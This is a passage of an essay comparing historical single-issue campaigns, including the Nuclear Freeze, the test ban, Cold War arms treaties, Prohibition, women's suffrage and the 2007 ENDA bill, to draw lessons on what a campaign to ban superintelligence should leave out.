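In April 1982, the Federation of American Scientists thought the Freeze might become a nuclear equivalent of the right-to-life movement, whose supporters often choose candidates on one issue. In 1984, far too few Freeze supporters voted that way. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, told disarmament leaders what they wanted to hear and then, according to Kehler, "minced words" when speaking to general audiences.

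Reagan's staff had meanwhile studied how to take over the movement's appeal. Maar quotes one aide who argued in 1982 that they would not co-opt any significant part of it unless they adopted "freeze language". The following March, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile shield that he said could make nuclear weapons obsolete. Kehler laughed at the plan at first. At the 1984 Republican convention, he saw a film promoting SDI that called nuclear deterrence morally and economically bankrupt, and he thought the presenter had put on the wrong reel. Polls soon showed majorities for SDI nearly as large as those for the freeze. Kehler learned that people will support a simple alternative as readily as they support a simple demand.

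A campaign also can't stop its opponents from raising a divisive issue that it has left out. Opponents of the Freeze tried to tie it to abortion, on which its organisers had taken no position. When America's Catholic bishops backed a freeze, an unsigned memo of December 1982 suggested that the White House use "THE ABORTION ISSUE" against them. According to the memo, the bishops disagreed over whether the freeze or abortion mattered more, and Reagan could win back Catholic voters by stressing his opposition to abortion.

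Wittner gives the movement a great deal of credit for the changes in nuclear policy that followed. Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in autumn 1983, during mass protests in America and Europe, he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, met Western campaigners often and said he had absorbed their demands into his thinking. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and were cutting their arsenals. In 1987 the Freeze merged with an older group, SANE, to form what is now Peace Action.

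There is good evidence that protest mattered, but it doesn't show how much the Freeze in particular contributed. Reagan committed to talks about missiles in Europe in May 1981, before most Americans had heard of the campaign, and an account at the History News Network stresses pressure from West Germany and other allies. When Wittner presented his case at the Wilson Center, a historian and a retired arms negotiator broadly agreed with it but disputed important points. A retrospective for the Foreign Policy Association says that when Reagan embraced disarmament, people lost sight of the demand to stop producing the weapons and their raw materials. The movement did not get the halt it had asked for, but it got some things it had not put on the ballot, such as the removal of whole classes of missile.

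### The test ban and the end of fallout

Some radicals had expected the Freeze to disappoint them because of what happened to the campaign against nuclear testing in 1963. In *Smile and say "Freeze"*, Darnovsky (1982) mocked a movement that welcomed retired admirals and former CIA directors but would not oppose nuclear power. Her most serious objection, however, concerned the earlier campaign.

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested most of their bombs in the open air, which scattered radioactive particles over great distances. This fallout included strontium-90, which behaves like calcium in the body. Scientists found it in milk and in children's teeth, and parents who had no views on military strategy could understand why that was bad. Fear of fallout helped build pressure for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963. It prohibited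 tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The 1963 test ban treaty didn't prohibit underground tests, and the superpowers went on to conduct hundreds more of them. Darnovsky points out that American military leaders had demanded promises of more money for weapons research and development in return for accepting the treaty. By the time this became clear, she writes, "the movement was nowhere to be seen". In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race* called the test ban peripheral to the arms race.

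Darnovsky blames the movement's narrow focus. That is part of the explanation, but many campaigners had wanted to end all tests, and a complete ban would have hampered the development of new weapons. The governments couldn't agree on how to inspect for underground explosions, so they banned only tests elsewhere, which were the ones that most worried the public. Once the fallout stopped, ordinary parents lost their strongest reason to keep campaigning, although the bombs were as dangerous as before. Tension had also eased after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Vietnam War soon took up many activists' time.

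Campaigners against superintelligence can draw opposite lessons from this. The parents' departure supports Soares's advice to talk about the main danger from the start. But without strontium-90 in the milk, there might have been no treaty. The treaty was worth having for its own sake, since it spared a great many people from radiation.

### How far governments kept nuclear war separate

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses a Cold War example about governments. It claims they treated nuclear annihilation as "different in kind" from defeat by a rival, and cites as evidence the hotline between Washington and Moscow and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

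The direct line fits the claim well. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to transmit, translate and deliver. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a permanent teleprinter link for emergencies. Neither made the link conditional on settling their disputes over Berlin, Cuba or anything else. It was also cheap, and neither side gave up any weapons for it.

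The Non-Proliferation Treaty required more of its signatories, and the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union delayed it but did not stop it. The two countries drafted much of the treaty together while the Soviets were arming North Vietnam against American troops, and both signed it in July 1968. Seven weeks later, Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia. The US Senate postponed its vote on the treaty but consented in March 1969, and the treaty came into force in 1970.

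The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less useful example of a single demand. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Many countries without nuclear weapons would probably have refused a ban that offered them nothing in return. The treaty was also easier for the two superpowers to accept because it mostly restricted other countries and let the superpowers keep their arsenals.

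The United States and the Soviet Union found it harder to keep politics out of agreements that limited their own weapons. When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he and his adviser Henry Kissinger adopted a policy they called linkage, telling Moscow that it couldn't expect cooperation on arms while it exploited tension elsewhere. They delayed strategic arms talks for most of the year, partly in the hope of Soviet help over Vietnam, but got little. In May 1972 the Soviets had to decide whether to link the two issues themselves, after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were docked. Leonid Brezhnev received Nixon in Moscow anyway, and the two leaders signed SALT I, the first limits on strategic arms, 18 days after Nixon announced the mining.

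Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, and it was already in difficulty in the Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. In January, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and it never came to a vote. The invasion had not changed the number of warheads on either side. If American politicians had regarded nuclear war as a separate kind of threat, the invasion would have been a reason to ratify quickly, since it made war more likely. Yet both countries kept broadly to the treaty's limits until 1986, so the separation partly survived. In Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, Forsberg named the treaty's failure as one of the origins of the Freeze.

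The best example in favor of separating demands is the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Gorbachev and Reagan came close to agreeing on very large cuts in long-range missiles and the removal of their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. But Gorbachev offered these as a package with a ten-year restriction of the Strategic Defense Initiative to laboratory research. Reagan wouldn't accept that restriction, and the summit ended with nothing signed.

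The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued at a Moscow conference in February 1987 that the Soviet Union should stop making the cuts depend on limits to SDI. At the end of that month, Gorbachev announced that he would seek a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. In December, he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 of them. Gorbachev still opposed SDI, but he had stopped letting it hold up everything else. In 1989 his government did much the same in the talks on long-range weapons, which led to a treaty in 1991.

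### Negotiation arithmetic

How much each side valued each added issue explains the differences between these cases. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose, and examines what happens when they add or remove issues. An agreement is possible only if every party prefers it to no agreement, and Sebenius calls the range of such agreements the zone of possible agreement. Adding an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or eliminate this zone, or let a powerful party extract a one-sided gain.

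Some invented scores show how. A positive score means that a government prefers the deal to no deal, and for simplicity the scores for separate issues add up.

| What the deal covers | Government A | Government B | Would both sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile cuts | +2 | +2 | Yes |
| Missile cuts and limits on missile defence | −3 | +5 | No |
| Recognition of borders | −1 | +3 | No |
| Access to a divided city | +3 | −1 | No |
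| Borders and access together | +2 | +2 | Yes |

The first two rows resemble Reykjavik. Limits on missile defence are worth 3 to B but −5 to A, so adding them turns a deal that both governments want into one that A refuses. B can still get the missile cuts by dropping the limits. It could also try adding a third issue to compensate A, since B would gain 5 from the whole package and could give up some of that. Gorbachev apparently had nothing to offer that Reagan valued as much as SDI.

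In the last three rows, neither issue can succeed alone because one government would lose, but combining them leaves both governments better off. West Germany linked two issues in a similar way in the early 1970s. It had signed a treaty that accepted Europe's existing borders, as Moscow wanted, but would not ratify it until the Soviets agreed to secure access to West Berlin. They agreed, and both settlements took effect.

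Kissinger's linkage was closer to the one-sided kind. Someone who threatens to withhold missile cuts worth 2 to each side would also lose 2 by carrying out the threat, so it works best on an opponent who wants the cuts more. The Soviets evidently didn't want arms talks enough to secure North Vietnam's cooperation. Sebenius also warns that a longer list brings complexity, extra burdens and unforeseen connections, which is a reason to begin with a short one.

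Campaigners for a superintelligence ban can therefore keep demanding only the ban while diplomats work out what else a treaty should include. The United States and China might both prefer halting development to racing, and sign a treaty about nothing else. But if one of them expected to lose from a ban, negotiators might need to add something that government wanted, such as access to chips for medical or industrial uses. Provisions on AI art would be a poor addition, because it is hard to see what either government would give up to get them.

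### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear campaigners didn't have to persuade the American and Soviet governments that the danger was real, because both knew how many warheads they had. Reagan and Gorbachev both feared nuclear war, which gave them a reason to bargain that an American president and a Chinese leader may not have over superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons also had few customers. A freeze would have cost contractors and their employees a lot of money, but hardly anyone else would have missed new warheads. The Freeze campaign could therefore call them pure waste, which is harder to say of a technology from which many people expect great benefits.

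Forsberg could also argue that the superpowers were roughly equal, so a halt would favour neither. Reagan's officials disagreed, saying a freeze would lock the United States into inferiority. A halt to AI development would also preserve the present ranking, and whichever country was behind would have the stronger reason to refuse. Compliance could also be harder to check, because a better training method can fit on a laptop, whereas the inspectors the superpowers argued over in 1963 would have been looking for explosions.

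The most important difference may be the value of a partial success. Each missile that Reagan and Gorbachev scrapped could no longer be fired, even though thousands remained. The test ban did some good while the arms race continued, and the world had decades to negotiate the next treaty. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, one superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, so a ban that left out a single capable developer might only delay that.

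## What temperance, suffrage and gay rights campaigns left out

The Nuclear Freeze campaign left out other causes, such as abortion and Central America. American campaigns for women's votes and gay rights left out people who wanted exactly what those campaigns were asking for. This section begins with the campaign against alcohol, which was more like the Freeze and had both a broad organisation and a narrow one working towards the same law.

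### "Do Everything" and the Anti-Saloon League

In the winter of 1873, women in Hillsboro, Ohio, went into saloons to pray and to beg the owners to stop selling drink. Women in many other towns copied them, and the next year some of them founded the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU). Frances Willard became its president in 1879. Under her "Do Everything" policy, the WCTU also campaigned for labour laws, prison reform, a higher age of consent and votes for women, according to *Truth-Telling*, an online history of Willard and the journalist Ida B. Wells.

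Some WCTU members wanted to stick to alcohol, and warned that diverting a river into many channels would ruin it. Willard replied in *The Do Everything Policy*, an 1893 address, that the Nile was the most useful river because Egyptian farmers spread its water over as many fields as they could. Her better argument was that gambling houses, brothels, parts of the press and the political parties all helped the liquor trade, so the WCTU should attack them too, as a country at war attacks its enemy's allies. Despite the policy's name, she also set a limit, which was that the WCTU should deal only with the "temperance aspect" she said every reform had.

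The WCTU lost some members over its wide programme. Willard got it to support the small Prohibition Party, and in 1889 Judith Ellen Foster, a Republican lawyer from Iowa, led a group out in protest. The programme also caused trouble for the suffragists, because brewers assumed that women would vote against drink. In 1896, when men in California were about to vote on women's suffrage, Susan B. Anthony asked Willard to hold the WCTU's convention in another state. Willard agreed, but the liquor dealers campaigned against suffrage anyway, and it lost. Illustrators who join a campaign to halt advanced AI could similarly gain opponents who don't object to paying for illustrations.

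Howard Hyde Russell, a minister, founded the Anti-Saloon League in Oberlin, Ohio, in the year of Willard's address. *Anti-Saloon League*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the League the first non-partisan, single-issue interest group in modern American politics. It raised money and votes through Protestant churches and judged politicians only by how they voted on alcohol. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, a profile of the League's chief strategist, quotes Russell's view that the League's purpose was "administering political retribution".

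Retribution works best in close elections. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, and the "wet" candidate, who opposes restrictions on alcohol, leads the "dry" one by 510 to 490. If 50 voters, 25 from each side, follow the League's advice to vote dry, the dry candidate wins by 515 to 485. Those 50 people don't have to agree with the candidate, or with one another, about tariffs or trade unions.

In 1905 the League backed the Democratic challenger to Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had weakened a bill that would let residents vote saloons out of their districts. Herrick had won by a huge margin two years earlier, but this time he lost, although voters elected the other Republicans on the statewide ticket. The League also supported politicians who drank, as long as they voted dry.

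The League announced its campaign for a constitutional amendment in 1913, with the WCTU as an ally, according to Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League*. In December 1914 the House of Representatives voted 197 to 190 for an amendment, far short of the two-thirds it needed. The League then worked to elect more candidates who supported prohibition in 1916, and in December 1917 the House passed what became the Eighteenth Amendment by 282 to 128. Enough states had ratified it by January 1919.

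The League also had a good deal of luck. Taxes on alcohol had supplied about a third of federal revenue, but the income tax of 1913 offered a replacement. In 1917 the United States went to war with Germany. Many of the big brewers were of German descent, and their beer used grain that the country wanted to save for food. *From Temperance to Wheelerism* reports that Wheeler secretly started investigations into the loyalty of the brewers' association and the German-American Alliance while the states were considering the amendment. Party leaders also hoped an amendment would take a subject that divided their voters out of ordinary elections.

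The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Going Dry* credits the League with the national ban and concludes that the WCTU did little to bring it about. That seems harsh, because by the early 1900s the WCTU had persuaded every state to teach children about the dangers of alcohol, and many of those children were voters by 1917. After Willard died in 1898, her successors gave up most of the wider programme and concentrated on temperance, according to a textbook from Macmillan. The amendment's passage therefore didn't test her "Do Everything" policy against the League's method.

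Some of the causes that the League ignored did well without it. In 1880 the age of consent was 10 or 12 in most states, and by 1920 nearly all had raised it to 16 or 18, partly because of the WCTU. Willard's approach deserves credit for that, even if it did little for Prohibition. No lasting federal law protected child workers until 1938, but other groups were campaigning for them, and the League did not hinder those groups by staying silent.

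Prohibition lasted less than 14 years. Many politicians had voted for it more out of fear of the Anti-Saloon League than dislike of alcohol, and they changed sides when the public turned against it. A superintelligence ban would have to last much longer, so it would need legislators who believed in it, or at least lasting support from voters.

The WCTU's wide programme didn't protect all its members either. In 1890 Willard told a newspaper that drunken Black men were a danger to women and children across the South. Four years later the anti-lynching campaigner Ida B. Wells republished the interview in Britain and accused Willard of excusing the mobs to please white Southerners. Willard denied it, but the WCTU already had segregated branches in the South. The suffragists also accommodated white Southerners, though their programme was much narrower.

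### Votes for which women?

After the Civil War, the American Equal Rights Association demanded votes for women and Black people together. The Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress sent to the states in February 1869, prohibited states from denying anyone the vote because of race, but not because of sex. At the association's meeting that May, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and supported women's suffrage since 1848, argued that Black men needed the vote more urgently because mobs were killing them. When someone asked whether this was also true of Black women, Douglass said it was, but because they were Black, not because they were women.

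Anthony and Elizabeth Cady Stanton opposed the amendment. Clio Visualizing History's *Make the Southern States White* recounts that Stanton asked why newly freed men should get the vote before white women, whom she thought better qualified. She and Anthony founded a suffrage association that year, and Lucy Stone, who supported the amendment even though it left out women, helped found another.

Women waited another 50 years for an amendment of their own. Stanton and Anthony could fairly blame former allies for the delay, but an amendment for both Black suffrage and women's suffrage probably wouldn't have passed in 1869. Two years earlier, the men of Kansas had rejected both on the same day.

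The rival associations merged in 1890 as the National American Woman Suffrage Association (NAWSA). According to New York Heritage's *Overt Racism after 1890*, it focused increasingly on the vote alone, and some of its members argued that white women's votes would help preserve white supremacy. The South was hard to ignore because, by 1912, any 13 of the 48 states could block an amendment, and 11 had belonged to the Confederacy.

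According to Crusade for the Vote's *NAWSA United*, the National American Woman Suffrage Association (NAWSA) let Black women join under its national rules, but its state and local branches could exclude them. It also held segregated conventions in Atlanta in 1895 and New Orleans in 1903. Susan B. Anthony asked Frederick Douglass to stay away from the Atlanta convention. She told Ida B. Wells that she had wanted to spare him humiliation, and that nothing should "get in the way of bringing the Southern white women into our suffrage association", according to Memphis Public Libraries' *Women’s Suffrage and Race*.

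At NAWSA's 1899 convention in Grand Rapids, Lottie Wilson Jackson, a Black delegate from Michigan, proposed a resolution that railways should not make Black women travel in smoking cars. The Greater Grand Rapids Women's History Council's *A Resolution for Racial Equality* notes that Black clubwomen knew future conventions would be in the South, where the trains were segregated. The resolution therefore affected who could comfortably attend the conventions. Southern delegates objected, Anthony said that women without votes were in no position to pass resolutions against railway companies, and the convention set the resolution aside.

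Four years later in New Orleans, Belle Kearney of Mississippi told the convention that women's suffrage would bring the South "immediate and durable white supremacy" (Speaking While Female, *Immediate and Durable White Supremacy*, 1903). Sylvanie Williams, a school principal in the same city, led the Phyllis Wheatley Club, whose members also worked for women's votes. White suffragists often failed to recognise that work, according to The Historic New Orleans Collection.

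It is hard to tell what NAWSA gained by all this. Only three of the former Confederate states, Texas, Arkansas and Tennessee, had ratified the Nineteenth Amendment when it took effect in August 1920. But the amendment had exactly the 36 states it needed, so it would have failed that summer without them. Nobody knows whether those legislatures would have voted differently if NAWSA had kept its conventions open.

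The accommodation didn't keep race out of the argument. The University of Alabama Libraries' *Race and the Movement* shows that white opponents in Alabama printed a circular that set the new amendment beside the Fifteenth to alarm readers. W. E. B. Du Bois had warned the suffragists that appeals to racism would defeat their own purpose. He was right that such appeals wouldn't satisfy the South, but the suffragists still won their amendment.

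The Nineteenth Amendment covered every woman, but Southern officials turned Black women away with the same poll taxes, literacy tests and threats that they used against Black men. In 1921 a delegation of Black women asked Alice Paul, who led the National Woman's Party, for help. She replied that this was a matter of race, not sex. Frederick Douglass had made the same distinction in 1869 to explain why Black men needed the vote first, and Paul used it to explain why Black women's votes were not her party's responsibility.

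Most Black women in the South could not vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, 45 years after the Nineteenth Amendment was supposed to give them the vote. The Act suspended literacy tests in much of the region and sent federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, Black registration rose from about 7 percent before the Act to nearly 60 percent in 1967. Many of the suffragists who might have helped these women had stopped campaigning long before the Act passed.

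### The 2007 employment bill

In 2007, employers in 31 American states could legally fire people for being gay, The Nation's *Does the ‘T’ Stand Alone?* reported. The Employment Non-Discrimination Act (ENDA) would have outlawed this. Members of Congress had proposed similar laws since the 1970s, and the version they introduced that spring was the first to also protect transgender people.

In late September the lead sponsor, Barney Frank, an openly gay congressman from Massachusetts, told advocates that this version didn't have the votes. He was particularly worried about Democrats in vulnerable districts, according to *Legislative Bargain Frays Some in LGBT Community* (Women's eNews, 2007). He proposed splitting it into a bill on sexual orientation, which could pass, and another on gender identity, which would have to wait.

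Frank gave his reasons in a speech to the House on 9 October, published in the Congressional Record as *Protecting People Against Discrimination Based on Their Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity* (2007). He argued that "any time you insist on doing everything all at once, you will do nothing". He expected the gender identity protections to lose by 50 or 60 votes, and thought such a defeat would make a later victory harder, because politicians who reverse a vote look inconsistent and some who would support a winning cause won't take a risk for a losing one. Meanwhile, millions of gay workers would go without protection that the House was ready to give them.

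Frank had some evidence that including transgender people lost votes. An earlier Senate measure on hate crimes, limited to sexual orientation, had 12 Republican supporters, while only eight Republicans backed the version that covered transgender people. Those eight were still just enough to give it the 60 votes it needed. Frank also appealed to history, noting that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had left out housing and that Black men had won the vote before white women did.

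More than 300 organisations disagreed and opposed any bill that left out gender identity. One of them, the legal group Lambda Legal, argued that a narrow law might not even protect gay people, because an employer could claim to have fired a man for being effeminate. Frank replied that many states had narrow laws and that the group hadn't found one case of this happening. Others thought it pointless to divide the movement over a bill that President Bush was likely to veto. Frank answered that these groups would still oppose a narrow bill in 2009, even with a friendly president in office. He was probably right, since they objected on principle.

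He was less convincing when he predicted that a narrow law would calm people's fears within a year and make it easier to protect transgender workers. His own state passed a law on sexual orientation in 1989 but didn't add gender identity until 2011, and New York, which he cited as a model, took from 2002 to 2019 to do the same.

The House passed the narrow bill in November by 235 to 184, according to ProPublica's vote record. Congresswoman Tammy Baldwin planned an amendment to restore gender identity to the bill, and told reporters in October that it might pass by a "razor, razor thin" margin (Windy City Times, 2007). She withdrew it before a vote (Roll Call, *GOP Support for Gay Rights Measure Slips*, 2010), so nobody knows whether the inclusive bill would have passed.

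The result gives some idea of how far apart Frank's and Baldwin's counts were. If everyone who opposed the narrow bill also opposed the inclusive one, the inclusive bill could have lost 25 of the narrow bill's supporters over gender identity and still passed. Frank's forecast implied that it would lose at least 50, and Baldwin's implied about half that number. Both had talked to their colleagues, but Frank warned in the same speech that politicians tend to sound more agreeable than they are.

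The narrow bill stalled in the Senate. Frank introduced an inclusive version in 2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers, but it never got a vote on the House floor. In November 2013 the Senate passed an inclusive bill by 64 to 32, with ten Republicans in favour, but the Republican Speaker of the House, John Boehner, refused to hold a vote on it. *Abandoning ENDA* (2014) points out that 80 percent of House Republicans had opposed even the narrow bill in 2007, so leaving out transgender people again would probably not have saved the 2013 bill.

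In June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already protected gay and transgender workers, because an employer who fires people for being gay or transgender treats them differently based on their sex. Both groups gained national protection on the same day. Removing gender identity from the 2007 bill had led to a historic House vote and a lasting quarrel, but the bill did not become law.

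### Whose issues advocacy groups neglect

These three cases can't establish a rule. All are American, and they were chosen because they are famous, which doesn't make them typical. The narrow campaigns that failed worst may be too obscure to come to mind. Counterexamples are also easy to find. In 1964 Howard Smith, a segregationist congressman from Virginia, added the word "sex" to the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, perhaps hoping to sink it. The bill passed anyway, and the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling depended on that word.

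A survey is a better guide to what advocacy groups usually do. For her book *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), the political scientist Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 national organisations that represented women, people of colour or people on low incomes, and interviewed officers at 40 of them. *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, her later paper, describes how she asked each organisation to rate its activity from 1 to 5 on several issues that affected different parts of its constituency.

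One issue for women's organisations was violence against women, which can affect any woman. Affirmative action in higher education mostly concerned women who went to college, a relatively advantaged group. Welfare reform mostly concerned poor women. Strolovitch found that a large majority of organisations were significantly less active on issues like welfare reform than on issues like affirmative action, even when the disadvantaged group was the larger one. The difference remained after she controlled for other possible explanations.

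She found the widest neglect among economic justice groups. Only eight of 66, or 12 percent, had done anything about public funding for reproductive health services, which matters a great deal to poor women. Their average score was 1.16, barely above the minimum and the lowest for any kind of organisation on any of the 22 issues in the survey. The head of one such group said that when it did act, it just signed on to "other people's stuff". Presumably this meant the work of reproductive rights groups, but they were less active on this issue than on late-term abortion or insurance coverage, and each kind of organisation could assume the other was dealing with public funding.

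Coalitions helped groups' most disadvantaged members less than one might expect. Groups were somewhat more likely to work in coalitions on these members' problems, but they put less money and energy into those coalitions than into others. Strolovitch doesn't think they did this on purpose. In *Intersectional Advocacy and Activism in Time and Under Stress*, she lists more than a dozen later studies that found a similar pattern. In Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, she describes groups that correct for it by reserving board seats for people from neglected groups, or by adopting rules that move those people's concerns up the agenda.

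The survey measured what organisations worked on, not whether narrow campaigns win more often than broad ones. But it gives a reason to check whether other groups can look after AI art, which is the usual reply to the objection that a separate campaign neglects present harms. Other groups plainly do look after famous actors and record companies. Freelance illustrators may have more to fear from their own side, since a coalition that negotiates licences could easily serve the owners of large catalogues first. Such neglect would be much closer to what Strolovitch found than MIRI leaving copyright out of a treaty.

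### Silence and trading away

Staying silent on an unrelated issue is very different from trading away part of a campaign's own constituency, though people often describe both as "leaving somebody out". A useful test is whether the people left out still get what the campaign promises everyone else. A prison reformer who supported the Anti-Saloon League got the same dry law as every other member, and could pursue prison reform elsewhere. Transgender workers wanted the protection that ENDA offered, but they lost it between the spring and September versions of the bill so that others could have it sooner.

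NAWSA's conduct is harder to classify. The Nineteenth Amendment covered Black and white women in the same words, so the formal demand never left Black women out. But NAWSA gave away their place in the movement, and with it much of the pressure that might have made officials obey the amendment. The railway resolution shows how a group can trade away some members' interests and present this as silence on an unrelated issue. Anthony could say that trains had nothing to do with votes, but Black delegates had to ride them to take part in a suffrage association.

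Leaving AI art out of a campaign for a superintelligence ban looks much more like the League's silence. A ban would protect illustrators and daily users of image generators equally. Omitting copyright would not remove illustrators from the demand, because copyright was never part of it. Protection from catastrophic risk is also harder to divide than votes or job protection. Congress could protect gay workers and leave transgender workers for later, but a ban could not protect only half the population from a rogue superintelligence.

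Campaigners could still end up trading away artists' rights for a ban. Suppose Congress offered to ban superintelligence in a law that also declared that training on copyrighted work was always legal, or cancelled the state laws that protect performers' likenesses. A campaign that endorsed this bargain might reasonably decide that survival mattered more than those rights, and many artists might agree, but it could no longer claim to take no position on copyright.

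PauseAI's 2024 proposal included a ban on training AI on copyrighted material. If a group recruited illustrators with a proposal like that and then dropped the copyright clause to win over a senator, the illustrators would have much the same complaint as the transgender advocates of 2007. A group that had never offered the clause would not face that complaint.

A campaign can also mistreat artists without changing its demands. Trazzi's first march avoided slogans that might put off engineers, which is an ordinary choice about what to say. Asking an illustrator to stay at home for the engineers' sake would be closer to what Anthony asked of Douglass. Yudkowsky and Soares rule that out by welcoming people who want to outlaw image generators, though an organiser who hopes to impress Anthropic employees may find it harder to welcome an illustrator carrying a placard that calls those employees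 thieves.
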